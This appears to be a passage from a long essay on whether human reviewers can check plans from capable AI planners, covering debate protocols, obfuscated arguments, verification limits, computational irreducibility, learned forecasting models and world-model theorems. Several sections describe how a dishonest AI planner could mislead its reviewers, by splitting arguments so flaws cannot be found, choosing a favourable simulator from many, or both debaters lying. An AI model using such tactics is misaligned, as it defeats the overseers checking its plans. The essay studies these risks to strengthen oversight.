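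Debate also works for long sequential computations. For Rule 30, the first AI writes out every cell up to the millionth row, and the second points to one that it says is wrong. The judge looks at that cell and the three above it. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calls this cross-examination and proves that for a computation made up of s elementary operations, the judge has to read only about log₂(s) + 3 bits, most of them to locate the disputed step. For a trillion operations, that is about 43 bits. Both AIs still have to do the whole computation.

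The original theory assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. The 2023 paper's doubly-efficient debate requires an honest debater to do only a little more work than solving the problem would take. In its basic form, the judge's computer does work roughly proportional to the memory the computation uses, and human judges answer a fixed number of questions however long the computation is. Some versions cover an AI that proposes a plan and argues at length that it will have the desired outcome.

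But the debaters must be able to write out reasoning that people could check in full if they had enough time. The fire lieutenant who ordered his crew out on a hunch couldn't have defended the order in such a debate. A network that simply recognises good market rules might be unable to defend its choices either.

Debate also needs one of the AIs to be honest. Chen and colleagues regard this as its most worrying assumption, since two AIs could both do better by lying, or one could be much more capable than the other. They show that a single AI is enough if the result would still hold when a small fraction of the human judgements were wrong, because the reviewer can then check a sample of the judgements. In experiments, though, a second AI seems to help. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises studies in which judges heard either a debate or a single AI adviser that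 had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. The judges were less accurate with the single adviser, and human judges often went wrong because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

### Obfuscated arguments

In a debate, even an honest and capable opponent may be unable to find the flaw in a false argument. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this problem of "obfuscated arguments" in 2020, after seeing it in their debate experiments.

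Suppose, for example, that an AI claims a number hundreds of digits long is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes. The AI divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains none. One of these claims is false. The opponent can run a quick test which shows that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and no known method can find them in a reasonable time. Neither AI can therefore tell which claim is false, even though both can establish that one is. If the number were 10,403, the opponent would soon find the factor 101 and could challenge the range containing it.

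The official may face the same difficulty with a forecast built from 10,000 plausible claims about firms and power stations. If the opponent can't find a mistake, there may be none, or the planner may have split up the argument so that nobody can find the mistake.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) has the opponent estimate how likely each claim is to be true instead of picking out the false one. The first AI then has to choose an estimate that it thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. Suppose exactly one of ten claims is false and nobody knows which. The opponent gives each a 90% chance of being true. The first AI can hardly do better than pick a claim at random. That claim is probably true, in which case the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. The first AI's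 reward depends on the size of the error, so it gains little from hiding a flaw that it can't find either.

This protects the judge from false arguments at the price of rejecting some true ones. A correct argument succeeds only if it is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts don't greatly change the probability of its conclusion. (An early version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Later co-authors found and fixed the error.)

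*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and the planner says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 must be wrong, so an opponent that checks one at random has about a one in four chance of finding a mistake. But if the planner says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single mistake overturns it, and the opponent might have to check all 50 to find it. Under this protocol, the opponent can object that the argument is too fragile, and the planner then loses.

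They measure fragility with a number, ρ, such that the opponent has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false part. If each part rests on a similar argument of its own, the chance shrinks at every level, as in this comparison for three levels:

| Support for each claim | ρ | Debates needed, on average, to catch one false claim | Items in the full argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers, where a majority is enough | about 4 | about 60 | 970,299 |
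| 50 of 99 papers, where a majority is enough | 50 | 125,000 | 970,299 |
| 20 of 20 conditions, all of them necessary | 20 | 8,000 | 8,000 |

In the last row, debate saves the reviewer no work. Many plans are like this because they fail if any single part fails. An official could require backups so that no single failure matters, which would make the plan safer and easier to check. But some good plans have no room for backups, and the official would have to reject them.

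Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses only human judgements, without any knowledge of how people reach them. Further progress will therefore require some of that knowledge, not just better rules of debate.

### Questioning a model that is too large to read

Another idea is to turn what the model has learned into something that people can use to make their own predictions. Barnes named it imitative generalization in 2021, building on a proposal of Christiano's. Training searches for a set of notes, z, with the highest score on this scale:

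log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)

P(z) is how plausible people find the notes before they see the data. Each P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z) is the probability that people with the notes would assign to the correct answer in a known case. Since asking people about every case would take too long, a network learns to imitate their answers.

Suppose that for ten years, electricity prices jumped whenever the wind dropped after dark, and that by coincidence the national football team was playing on every such evening. Notes that explained the jumps by wind and notes that explained them by football would fit the record equally well. People find the wind explanation far more plausible, so the wind notes get the higher score. An official who has the wind notes can also work out what to expect if the new rules pay for batteries. A network trained only on past prices might have learned either pattern, and the difference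 wouldn't show until a calm evening without a match.

A full set of notes could still take many careers to read. Christiano therefore suggests storing them in another network that people can question, for example about what a firm would offer if its largest plant broke down. People would check its answers against each other and could use debate for the difficult ones, which brings back the problem of obfuscated arguments. Forecasts from people with notes might also be less accurate than the original network's, in which case that network would still contain information that its reviewers lacked.

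### Whether checking is generally easier

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), John Wentworth disputes the assumption behind this view, that checking a solution is easier than finding one. People often support the assumption with problems such as finding a divisor, but these belong to a class defined by how quickly a solution can be checked, so they are no guide to problems outside it. For example, anyone can write a program that halts, but the halting problem shows that no general method can check whether any given program will halt.

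The objection does not apply to the claim that a particular run gave a particular output, because interactive proofs and succinct arguments can confirm this for any computation once somebody has carried it out. It is much stronger against the claim that a plan is good, since a reviewer may have to search for a flaw that could be anywhere. A plan designed to hide its flaws could be harder to check than a typical one.

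The official could reply that the planner should be responsible for finding plans people can check. If plans have to come with a proof or survive a debate, the planner can get approval only by looking for plans that are easy to check. This is a fair answer, but as with Christiano's particle accelerator, people would have to give up any good plan that lacks an argument they can check.

### From the model to the world

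A certificate for a computation proves that the model yields a certain prediction. It does not prove that the model matches the world.

Suppose the planner simulates a year of trading under the new rules and proves that the simulated market had no blackouts. If the simulator doesn't account for gas pipelines freezing, the proof is still valid, but the real market could have blackouts in January. Chaos can also make a prediction wrong, even when the model is right. A certified simulation of Heninger's pinball table would be exact for the recorded starting position, but the ball on the real table could be anywhere after twelve bounces.

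A dishonest planner can exploit this without making any false calculations. Suppose 1,000 versions of the simulator fit past prices about equally well, and 30 of them predict no blackouts. The planner could choose one of the 30 and certify its run. The official can make this harder by requiring the planner to commit to a simulator before anyone proposes a plan, or by asking for a certified count of how many of the 1,000 versions predict blackouts, since counting is also a computation. The count would show that 970 versions predict blackouts, but it wouldn't help if all 1,000 left out the pipelines.

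Debate can do more, because the opposing AI can bring up the pipelines itself. The official then needs evidence about real pipelines or, failing that, about how well the simulator has predicted earlier winters. If nobody has recorded how the pipelines behave at −20 °C, neither AI can settle the question by argument, and someone will have to test the pipelines.

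## Can a learned model skip the simulation?

The argument about planners and reviewers assumed that both must either simulate an irreducible process in full or guess its outcome. Mathematicians have proved something close to this for a few problems, none of which closely resembles an electricity market. Trained networks predict the weather and the shapes of proteins with a tiny fraction of the computation that a full simulation needs, though they predict less than the simulation would.

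### What mathematicians have proved

In 1965, Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published the time hierarchy theorem, which guarantees that some problems have no quick solution. The idea behind the proof starts with a hypothetical forecaster that can take any program and any large number t and work out, in well under t steps, what the program will print by step t.

1. Write a contrary program. It asks the forecaster what the contrary program itself will print by step t, and then prints something else.
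2. The forecaster answers in well under t steps, so the contrary program finishes before step t.
3. The forecast was therefore wrong, so no such forecaster exists.

This rules out a shortcut that works for every program, but it implies little about programs that weren't designed to defeat prediction. Rule 150, for example, has a shortcut that only requires checking a few binary digits.

A few natural problems have been proved to have no quick general method. In 1981, Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that the work of deciding who wins at chess grows exponentially with the size of the board, whatever the method. But the theorem doesn't rule out a quick method for the one board size people play on.

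Nobody has proved that Rule 30 has no shortcut. Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, a page by an independent research project, listed all three prize questions as open in October 2026, including the one about the work needed to find the nth centre cell. Wolfram notes that most known lower bounds on such work are just the time needed to read the input, which for the millionth cell is twenty binary digits long.

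Two papers from September 2026 show how far the search for a shortcut has got. *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* studies the diagonal lines of cells in the pattern. Each diagonal has a formula that gives any of its cells with very little work. But written out in full, the formula has 105 terms for the 20th diagonal and 64,939 for the 44th. The nth centre cell lies on the nth diagonal, so finding each centre cell this way requires working out a new formula first.

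*Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) rules out one kind of very simple shortcut: a machine that reads the binary digits of n from the right and keeps track of what it has read by switching between a small, fixed number of states. Four states are enough to produce the column beside Rule 150's centre. Rule 30's centre column needs at least 8,191, but an ordinary computer has vastly more states than that.

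A pattern can also look too complicated to predict and still have a shortcut. Wolfram gives the example of writing the powers of 3 in base 6, one below the other. The digits form a complicated pattern, which a cellular automaton generates row by row. Row n is just 3ⁿ, which someone would probably never discover by looking at the cells, but anyone who knows it can compute row 1,000,000 with 25 multiplications (of very long numbers) by repeated squaring.

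### A census of small machines

Proving that no program is faster is hard because there are infinitely many programs. Wolfram's *P vs. NP and the Difficulty of Computation* (2026) avoids this problem by considering only programs up to a limited size and running all of them.

He examined all 2,985,984 Turing machines with three internal states and two tape symbols. Each machine starts with a whole number in binary on its tape and stops when its head moves off the right-hand end. The digits left on the tape are its output. About 1.46 million of the machines always stop, and they compute about 18,000 different functions. For some 13,000 of these functions, only one machine computes the function, apart from a trivially different version of it. That machine's running time is therefore the shortest possible for a machine of that size. For a few of these functions, this minimum time grows exponentially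 with the length of the input.

So these functions are irreducible for three-state machines, but they may not be for anything larger. Machine 1342057 takes exponential time just to add a correction to its input. The corrections repeat every 16 inputs, so the input's last four binary digits determine which one to use. Wolfram found a four-state machine that computes the same function in at most seven steps for long inputs, which is just enough to move left across four digits and back off the end.

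Machine 600720 is a better candidate for real irreducibility. Given the number 34, it runs for 315,391 steps and produces a 346-digit number. Of the roughly 4.3 billion four-state machines, 1,602 compute the same function, and none is meaningfully faster.

Wolfram expects that as machines get larger, more and more functions will be like the second example. In his results so far, an extra state sometimes helps a lot with a slow function but often doesn't help at all. A limit on machines with three or four states does little to constrain a planner with billions of parameters, because a large model can store answers that a small one has to compute.

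### The fall of a standard assumption

When computer scientists can't prove that a problem is hard, they often assume that another, well-studied problem is hard and reason from there. A common choice is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ attempts. Known methods are faster but still take exponential time, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis is the assumption that every method must.

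OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. The algorithm also counts the solutions, which is a harder problem. An internal Claude model discovered it, and the result comes with a formal version in Lean. Every lower bound that depended on the hypothesis is now unsupported.

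A planner can't use any of this yet. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated how large a problem has to be before OpenAI's method does anything other than try every setting. Even the improved version in the paper's appendix needs at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits, so it is an exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory.

I would be wary of any case for the reviewer that relied on assumed hardness after this, but an asymptotic speed-up isn't foresight either.

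### Settling for a summary

A planner rarely needs to know everything about a process. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), Israeli and Goldenfeld tested how much difference this makes by coarse-graining the 256 elementary automata, which means replacing each with a simpler description that keeps only some of its features.

Their method divides the row into blocks of N cells and summarises each block as a single cell. The summary is valid if running the automaton for N steps and then summarising always gives the same result as summarising first and then running a simpler automaton for one step. Anyone who only wants the summary can then run the simpler automaton instead.

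In Rule 146, for example, a new cell is black if the three cells above it are 001, 100 or 111, and the resulting patterns look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks of three and counted a block as black only if all three cells were black. This gives a simpler automaton, Rule 128, in which a cell is black only if all three cells above it are black.

To see why this works, suppose three cells in a row have just turned black, and look at what was above the leftmost:

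1. If it was 001, the middle cell had 01 and something else above it, which gives white.
2. If it was 100, the middle cell must have had 001 above it to turn black. The rightmost cell then had 01 and something else above it, which gives white.
3. So it was 111. The middle cell then had 11 and something else above it, which gives black only for 111, and the same goes for the rightmost.

Three black cells in a row therefore appear only beneath five black cells in a row. It follows that a block is all black only if it and both neighbouring blocks were all black three steps earlier, which is Rule 128 applied to blocks instead of cells.

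The summary gives a real shortcut. A stripe of 1,001 black cells loses one cell from each end at every step, so it will be three cells wide after 499 steps, regardless of the surrounding cells. But the wide stripes soon disappear, and Rule 128 then shows only white while Rule 146 keeps changing. The forecast stays correct forever but gives no information about those later changes.

Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 automata. The 16 they couldn't coarse-grain were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, along with their mirror images and colour swaps. They didn't know whether more computing power would have helped.

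Some of the 240 successes are trivial. Rule 110, which is universal, never produces the sequence 01010 after the initial state, so checking whether a block is 01010 is a valid summary, but the answer is always no. Israeli and Goldenfeld's longer 2006 paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, gives a more useful example, a universal 14-colour automaton with a four-colour summary that correctly tracks three kinds of lasting structure and ignores the rest.

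Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, searched larger blocks of up to seven cells for summaries that are themselves elementary automata. They found 56 new summaries, all with blocks of five or six cells, but still none for the 16 failures.

Song and Grochow's work also shows that finding a summary can be much harder than checking one. Blocks of seven allow about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible summaries, and trying a thousand a second would take around 10²⁸ years. Their method needed only a laptop because it abandons whole families of summaries as soon as one case fails. A reviewer checking a summary that someone else has found has to go through at most about two million cases. If the planner's shortcut is of this kind, the official can both read and confirm it.

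### Networks trained on automata

A network doesn't need an exact summary, since it can learn whatever regularities its examples contain. Some automata have a perfect shortcut that it could learn. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) uses Rule 102, in which a new cell is black if either the cell above it or that cell's right-hand neighbour is black, but not both. After two steps, three starting cells are involved, but the middle one has been counted twice and cancels out. By the same reasoning, a cell's colour after 2²⁰ steps depends on only two starting cells, and comparing them replaces about 550 billion cell updates.

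Wolfram tried a harder case in 2024. He trained a network with 59 layers and about 800,000 parameters on 32 million histories of an automaton that mixes simple and complicated behaviour. The network saw the top half of each 64-cell-wide history and had to predict the bottom half. It was basically right where the behaviour was simple. Elsewhere it was often roughly right but lost the details, and once a prediction had gone slightly wrong, it kept getting worse. More training helped, though the improvement seemed to be levelling off. He had also tried, without success, to find a network that predicts Rule 30's centre column.

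This result comes from one small network and one automaton, and the 32 million examples cover fewer than two in a trillion of the possible starting rows. A larger network might do better.

*Beyond Memorization* (Rodkin et al., 2025) tested several kinds of neural network on cellular automata, including transformers, the design behind most language models. The rules and starting rows were random, so that memorising wouldn't help. Most of the networks learned to work out the rule from examples and predict the next row accurately, but accuracy fell sharply when they had to predict several rows ahead in one go. It improved when the networks were given more layers, or allowed to reuse their layers or spend more computation on each answer. All of these changes let a network carry out more steps, so the results suggest that the networks had learned to simulate the automaton and hadn't found a way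 to skip the simulation.

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu et al., 2025) offers a general explanation. A network with a fixed number of layers can do a huge number of calculations in parallel, but only a fixed number in sequence. The paper argues that some problems, including predicting certain automata and systems of many interacting bodies, need a long chain of dependent steps, and that making the layers wider can't make up for having too few of them.

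In 2006, Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved that predicting Rule 110 is P-complete, which means that any problem an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable time translates into a question about Rule 110. If a shallow network of reasonable size could always predict Rule 110, shallow networks could solve all those problems, which few computer scientists believe is possible.

However, nobody has proved that they can't, and the argument concerns exact answers in the worst case. It also doesn't apply to a model that writes down intermediate results and continues from them, as language models do when they reason at length, although a model that does this for every step of the process is running a simulation.

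### Weather

The atmosphere is a harder test than an automaton in that nobody knows its exact starting state, but it is also easier because forecasters don't need to predict where every molecule will go.

A conventional weather forecast divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses the laws of physics to calculate what happens in each, a few minutes at a time. GraphCast, a neural network from Google DeepMind, moves ahead six hours at a time. It produces a ten-day forecast in 40 steps, which take less than a minute on a single AI chip, while the conventional model needs a supercomputer. *Learning Skillful Medium-Range Global Weather Forecasting* (Lam et al., 2023) compared GraphCast with the leading physics-based forecast, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), and found GraphCast more accurate on about 90% of 1,380 measures.

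So GraphCast skips most but not all of the simulation. It also depends on physics-based models. ECMWF used one to reconstruct the 39 years of past weather that GraphCast learned from, and each forecast starts from an estimate of the current weather that also comes from such a model.

It was trained to keep its average error small, which makes its longer forecasts blurry. If a storm could pass north or south of a city, a weak smear across both paths has a smaller average error than a sharp storm in the wrong place. GenCast, a later DeepMind network, instead produces many sharp alternative forecasts. Price and colleagues (2024) report in *Probabilistic Weather Forecasting with Machine Learning* that GenCast did better than ECMWF's set of alternative forecasts on 97% of 1,320 measures and took eight minutes for each 15-day forecast. Since February 2025, ECMWF has issued forecasts from its own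 AI model alongside its physics-based ones.

This doesn't show that the networks have overcome chaos. For *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) made very small changes to the starting weather and ran Pangu-Weather, a network from Huawei. In physics-based models, errors that small grow very fast at first, which is why better measurements can extend a forecast only so far, but in Pangu-Weather they didn't. Taken at face value, this result would mean that weather is predictable without limit. With errors as large as those in real measurements, Pangu-Weather behaved much more like the physics-based models.

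In *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) reached the more hopeful conclusion that good forecasts far beyond two weeks are possible if the starting state is accurate enough. They adjusted the starting weather to make GraphCast's forecasts match what later happened. This cut the ten-day error by 86% on average, and the forecasts stayed useful for more than 30 days.

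But finding those starting states required knowing the later weather, so nobody could have made these forecasts at the time. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to Pangu-Weather, the error fell by at most 21%, and the gain peaked at four days. Much of the adjustment must have compensated for GraphCast's faults. A network that underestimates the growth of small errors, the problem Selz and Craig found, is a poor tool for measuring how far ahead anyone can predict.

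### Proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Simulating the folding means tracking every atom through an enormous number of tiny steps. *How Fast-Folding Proteins Fold* (Lindorff-Larsen et al., 2011) reports simulations of twelve proteins folding, run on a purpose-built supercomputer. The longest of them had 80 amino acids, while many proteins have several hundred.

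A theoretical result also gave reason for pessimism. Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved in 1998 that finding the best shape is NP-complete even in a simplified model where the chain lies on a grid, which makes it roughly as hard as 3-SAT.

AlphaFold 2, another DeepMind network, predicts a protein's final shape without simulating the folding, usually within minutes or hours. It was tested in a 2020 contest whose organisers kept the measured shapes secret until the predictions were in. Its typical error in the position of the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, about the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. Jumper and colleagues describe the network in *Highly Accurate Protein Structure Prediction with AlphaFold* (2021).

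The hardness proof was correct, but it covers every possible chain, while evolution has favoured chains that fold quickly and reliably. AlphaFold 2 also compares each protein with its relatives in other species. If two amino acids far apart on the chain tend to change together, they probably touch in the folded shape. The network uses these patterns, which come from a vast amount of evolutionary trial and error, to help predict the shape.

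The network is much less informative about anything except the final shape. *Current Structure Predictors Are Not Learning the Physics of Protein Folding* (Outeiral, Nissley and Deane, 2022) found that such networks gave little reliable information about the route a protein takes as it folds. Some proteins switch between two shapes. *AlphaFold2 Fails to Predict Protein Fold Switching* (Chakravarty and Porter, 2022) tested AlphaFold 2 on these proteins and found that 94% of its predictions matched one known shape and missed the other.

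Much that looked irreducible in both weather and proteins was reducible for the quantities people wanted. Predicting them took a trained network with tens of millions of parameters, and the exact details still can't be predicted. This counts against the view that a planner must either simulate in full or guess. It is weaker evidence that a planner could foresee anything it liked, because both networks learned from decades of measurements and addressed a question with a fairly stable answer.

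### Trusting a model for its record

Forecasters and biologists use these networks without reading their parameters, because anyone can compare the predictions with what happened. An official could likewise judge the planner's model by its past predictions. That record is strong evidence if it is long, the cases are independent and the next case resembles them.

Suppose the model has correctly forecast whether the power would stay on for each of 3,650 days. If the days are independent, the official can be 95% confident that the model's forecasts are wrong on fewer than about one day in 1,200. If the model has instead correctly predicted the results of ten market reforms, then by the same calculation the official can't rule out a failure rate of one in four.

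It is harder to judge whether a new case resembles earlier ones. In Wolfram's census, machine 1955095 stops after a modest number of steps for every input up to 41 but runs forever on 42. Its runs on the earlier inputs show no sign that this will happen.

Weather networks show the same weakness in a milder form. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?*, Sun and colleagues (2025) removed all strong tropical cyclones from a network's training data and then tested it on the strongest ones. It consistently underestimated their strength. But when they removed strong cyclones from only one ocean region, the network could still forecast them there because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere. In *Numerical Models Outperform AI Weather Forecasts of Record-Breaking Extremes*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared several leading networks with ECMWF's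 physics-based model. The networks did worse on record-breaking heat, cold and wind, and their errors grew with the margin by which the weather broke the record.

A reviewer who looked only at average scores would have preferred the networks even in the cases where the older model was better. Separate scores for extreme weather would have revealed the problem if there had been enough extreme weather to score.

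A planner uses the model to choose among plans, which adds a difficulty that weather forecasts don't have. Suppose 10,000 versions of the market rules are equally good, and the model's errors in rating them follow a bell curve. The version with the highest rating will be overrated by nearly four times the model's typical error. The model's record on ordinary days wouldn't reveal this, because nobody picked those days for their high forecasts. The official would need to compare the model's ratings of the plans it ranked highest with the results after people had tried them.

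## Do successful plans depend on unpredictable processes?

Nobody can predict more than about twelve bounces on Heninger's pinball table, but this doesn't limit a player's score, because good players don't rely on predicting bounces. They catch the ball on a flipper, hold it still, and aim for a ramp that scores points and rolls the ball back to them. The best can keep this up until they get tired.

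If this is typical, the second premise of the argument about planners and reviewers is false. Even if most of the world is irreducible or chaotic, a planner can choose plans that avoid the unpredictable parts or control them. What the reviewer can know about such a plan depends on how the plan avoids or controls those parts.

### Correcting instead of predicting

Heninger's player launches the ball and then only watches. Suppose that something could also correct the ball's path along the way. Any error grows at least fivefold with each bounce, so the precision needed to keep hitting the disks, which have a radius of 2 cm, depends on how often the corrections come:

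| Time between corrections | Largest error a correction can leave |
|---|---|
| 1 bounce | 4 mm |
| 3 bounces | 0.16 mm |
| 6 bounces | about a thousandth of a millimetre |
| 12 bounces | less than the width of an atom |

With a fairly crude correction after every bounce, the ball could stay on course indefinitely.

The corrections can also be tiny, because the table amplifies them as it amplifies errors. Moving the ball by a thousandth of a millimetre shifts it by about 1.5 cm six bounces later. But choosing the right correction requires knowing the ball's position to about the same precision. Control therefore still requires predicting the ball's path, but only until the next correction.

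Nobody can predict when each household will boil a kettle, so electricity grids use automatic controls. These measure the grid's frequency, which falls when demand exceeds supply, and adjust the power stations within seconds. Fusion experiments likewise use fast controls to hold an unstable plasma in place with magnets.

Some unstable systems don't even need measurements. The physicist Pyotr Kapitza explained one of them in 1951, a rigid rod standing on a pivot with a weight at the top. Normally it falls over. If the rod is 20 cm long, a lean of a millionth of a degree grows to a whole degree in about two seconds. But if a motor shakes the pivot up and down fast enough, the rod stays upright:

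1. Suppose the rod leans slightly to the right. The shaking makes it wobble, so that it leans a little more when the pivot is at the top of its stroke and a little less at the bottom.
2. At the top, the pivot accelerates downwards, which tips the rod back towards upright. At the bottom, it accelerates upwards, which tips the rod further over.
3. The two accelerations are equally strong, but the helpful one acts when the rod leans more and so has more leverage. Each full stroke therefore gives the rod a small net push towards upright.
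4. This push outweighs gravity if a²ω² > 2gl. Here a is how far the pivot moves from its middle position, ω is 2π times the number of strokes per second, g is the acceleration due to gravity and l is the length of the rod.

About 32 strokes per second are enough to keep a 20 cm rod upright on a pivot that moves 1 cm each way. At 40 strokes per second, the rod recovers even from a lean of 50 degrees. The motor doesn't measure the lean, and nobody has to predict which way the rod would otherwise fall. A reviewer could approve the design after checking one inequality.

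A market is harder to control than a rod because firms notice the controls and adapt to them. If a regulator steps in whenever the price passes a certain level, a firm with enough market power can hold the price just below that level. Corrections also have to come before the error grows too large, so an official who can revise the market rules only once a year won't prevent a blackout that develops in ten minutes.

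### Choosing predictable plans

A planner can often avoid an unpredictable process. Suppose an AI ranks possible plans by their chance of success. A plan that needs ten independent coin flips to come up heads has less than one chance in a thousand, so it will rank near the bottom. Even if most plans depend on luck like this, the AI will recommend one that doesn't, if one exists. For example, a government that can't forecast next year's hurricanes can still reduce the damage by no longer subsidising insurance for coastal houses.

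An AI planner can select plans whose outcomes it can predict, which is a strong reply to the claim that chaos makes planning impossible. This helps the reviewer less, because those plans may not be predictable to anyone else. Some goals also leave no predictable option, such as beating an equally capable opponent or profiting from next week's share prices.

### What a planner can leave out of its model

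A planner may need to know very little to choose the best action. In an extreme example, an agent can press one of two buttons. The first leads to a world so chaotic that nobody can predict even its next state. The second earns 1 point, the most that any action can earn, and returns the agent to where it started. If the agent values a point at each step 90% as much as a point one step earlier, pressing the second button forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 points. The chaotic world can't be worth more, because no step there earns more than 1 point, so an agent that knows this maximum can ignore the first button.

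The example guarantees a perfect safe option, which is rare in real life. If the second button earned only 0.6 points, the agent would have to know whether the chaotic world yields more than that on average. This still wouldn't require predicting that world's individual states.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made the idea precise. They start with a policy π, which is a rule for choosing actions, and a function v that scores states. For each state s, the Bellman update is

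T(s) = expected value of r + γ v(s′)

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount (0.9 in the example). Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of scoring functions if they always give the same update. For the policy of always pressing the second button, a model in which the first button does nothing is value equivalent to the truth.

A model has less room for error when it has to serve more uses. In a world with ten states and two actions, it takes 180 independent numbers to specify how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. Under Grimm and colleagues' formula, a model that has to serve two policies and five scoring functions, all sufficiently different, can still vary in up to 100 independent ways, but with ten scoring functions it must match the true model exactly.

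DeepMind's MuZero had already shown that such a partial model can support very strong play. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues trained it to predict only the reward, the eventual result and which move to play. Its internal state didn't have to contain enough information to reconstruct the board. MuZero matched its predecessor AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules, which AlphaZero had needed. MuZero also set a new record across 57 Atari games.

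A model like this is unreliable for plans the planner doesn't favour. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested MuZero on two simple control tasks and the game Breakout. Its model became less accurate the more a policy differed from those that had produced its training data. MuZero still played well because its search concentrated on familiar moves, where the model was more accurate. So if an official asked such a planner what would happen under a rival proposal, the answer could be badly wrong even if the planner's own proposal was good.

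More recent planners leave out different things. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a model at Meta on more than a million hours of video, then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. The model predicts a compressed description of what comes next, which can follow a moving object while ignoring the exact position of each blade of grass. Robot arms using the model could pick up and place objects in two labs that had supplied none of the training data. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), the model needs about 16 seconds to plan each action, while a planner that generates every pixel needs about four minutes. In *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that predicting such descriptions also holds up better than predicting the raw input when the input contains unpredictable noise.

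MuZero can ignore whatever doesn't affect its reward, while V-JEPA 2 drops details that are hard to predict. V-JEPA 2 may therefore keep information that doesn't affect any reward. Other planners, such as Dreamer 4, keep more detail. Dreamer 4 practises inside a learned simulation of Minecraft and was the first agent to obtain diamonds in the game after learning only from recorded play (*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, 2025).

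### What a general agent has to know

The agent with two buttons has only one goal. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent that is good at many goals can't get by with so little. They consider an agent that can pursue any goal made up of at most n subgoals in sequence, and whose chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. From its choices alone, one can work out the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to some other state. The error is at most

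√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof works by offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose we want to know how often a sluice gate jams:

1. Offer the agent two ways to succeed. It can press a left-hand button, and then the gate must jam at most k times in the next 100 attempts to open it. Or it can press a right-hand button, and then the gate must jam more than k times.
2. A good enough agent presses the button for the likelier outcome, at least when the two chances are far apart.
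3. Repeat this for every k from 0 to 100. If the agent switches from the right-hand button to the left-hand one at around k = 30, the gate jams about 30% of the time.

The agent needs this information to choose well, whether or not anyone designed it to have a model. But the theorem allows a much larger error, relative to the true probability, for rare events. With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error for a gate that jams 30% of the time is at most 7 percentage points. If the gate jams once in a thousand attempts, the error can be up to 0.5 percentage points, nearly five times the true probability, so the agent could treat a jam as impossible and still meet the theorem's standard. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not have a model.

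The theorem also concerns single steps, and Rule 30 shows that knowing the rule for one step isn't enough to foresee the state many steps later. A general agent must therefore know how its world works, but it may be no better than anyone else at foreseeing where an irreducible process will end up.

The original proof assumes that the world has finitely many states, that its rules never change, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that it sees everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the world or act partly at random. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) proves a version for more limited agents. A robot that can reliably do certain tasks, such as picking up blocks with nothing on top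 of them, must have a predictive model of the parts of the world those tasks involve, but not necessarily of the rest.

The method of extracting the model may be the most useful part for a reviewer, because it only requires querying the agent, not reading its parameters. Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. It recovered the probabilities with a low average error, even though the agents failed completely at some goals. But at most 2,000 probabilities describe that world, and an electricity market has far more states.

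### Expecting a win without foreseeing the moves

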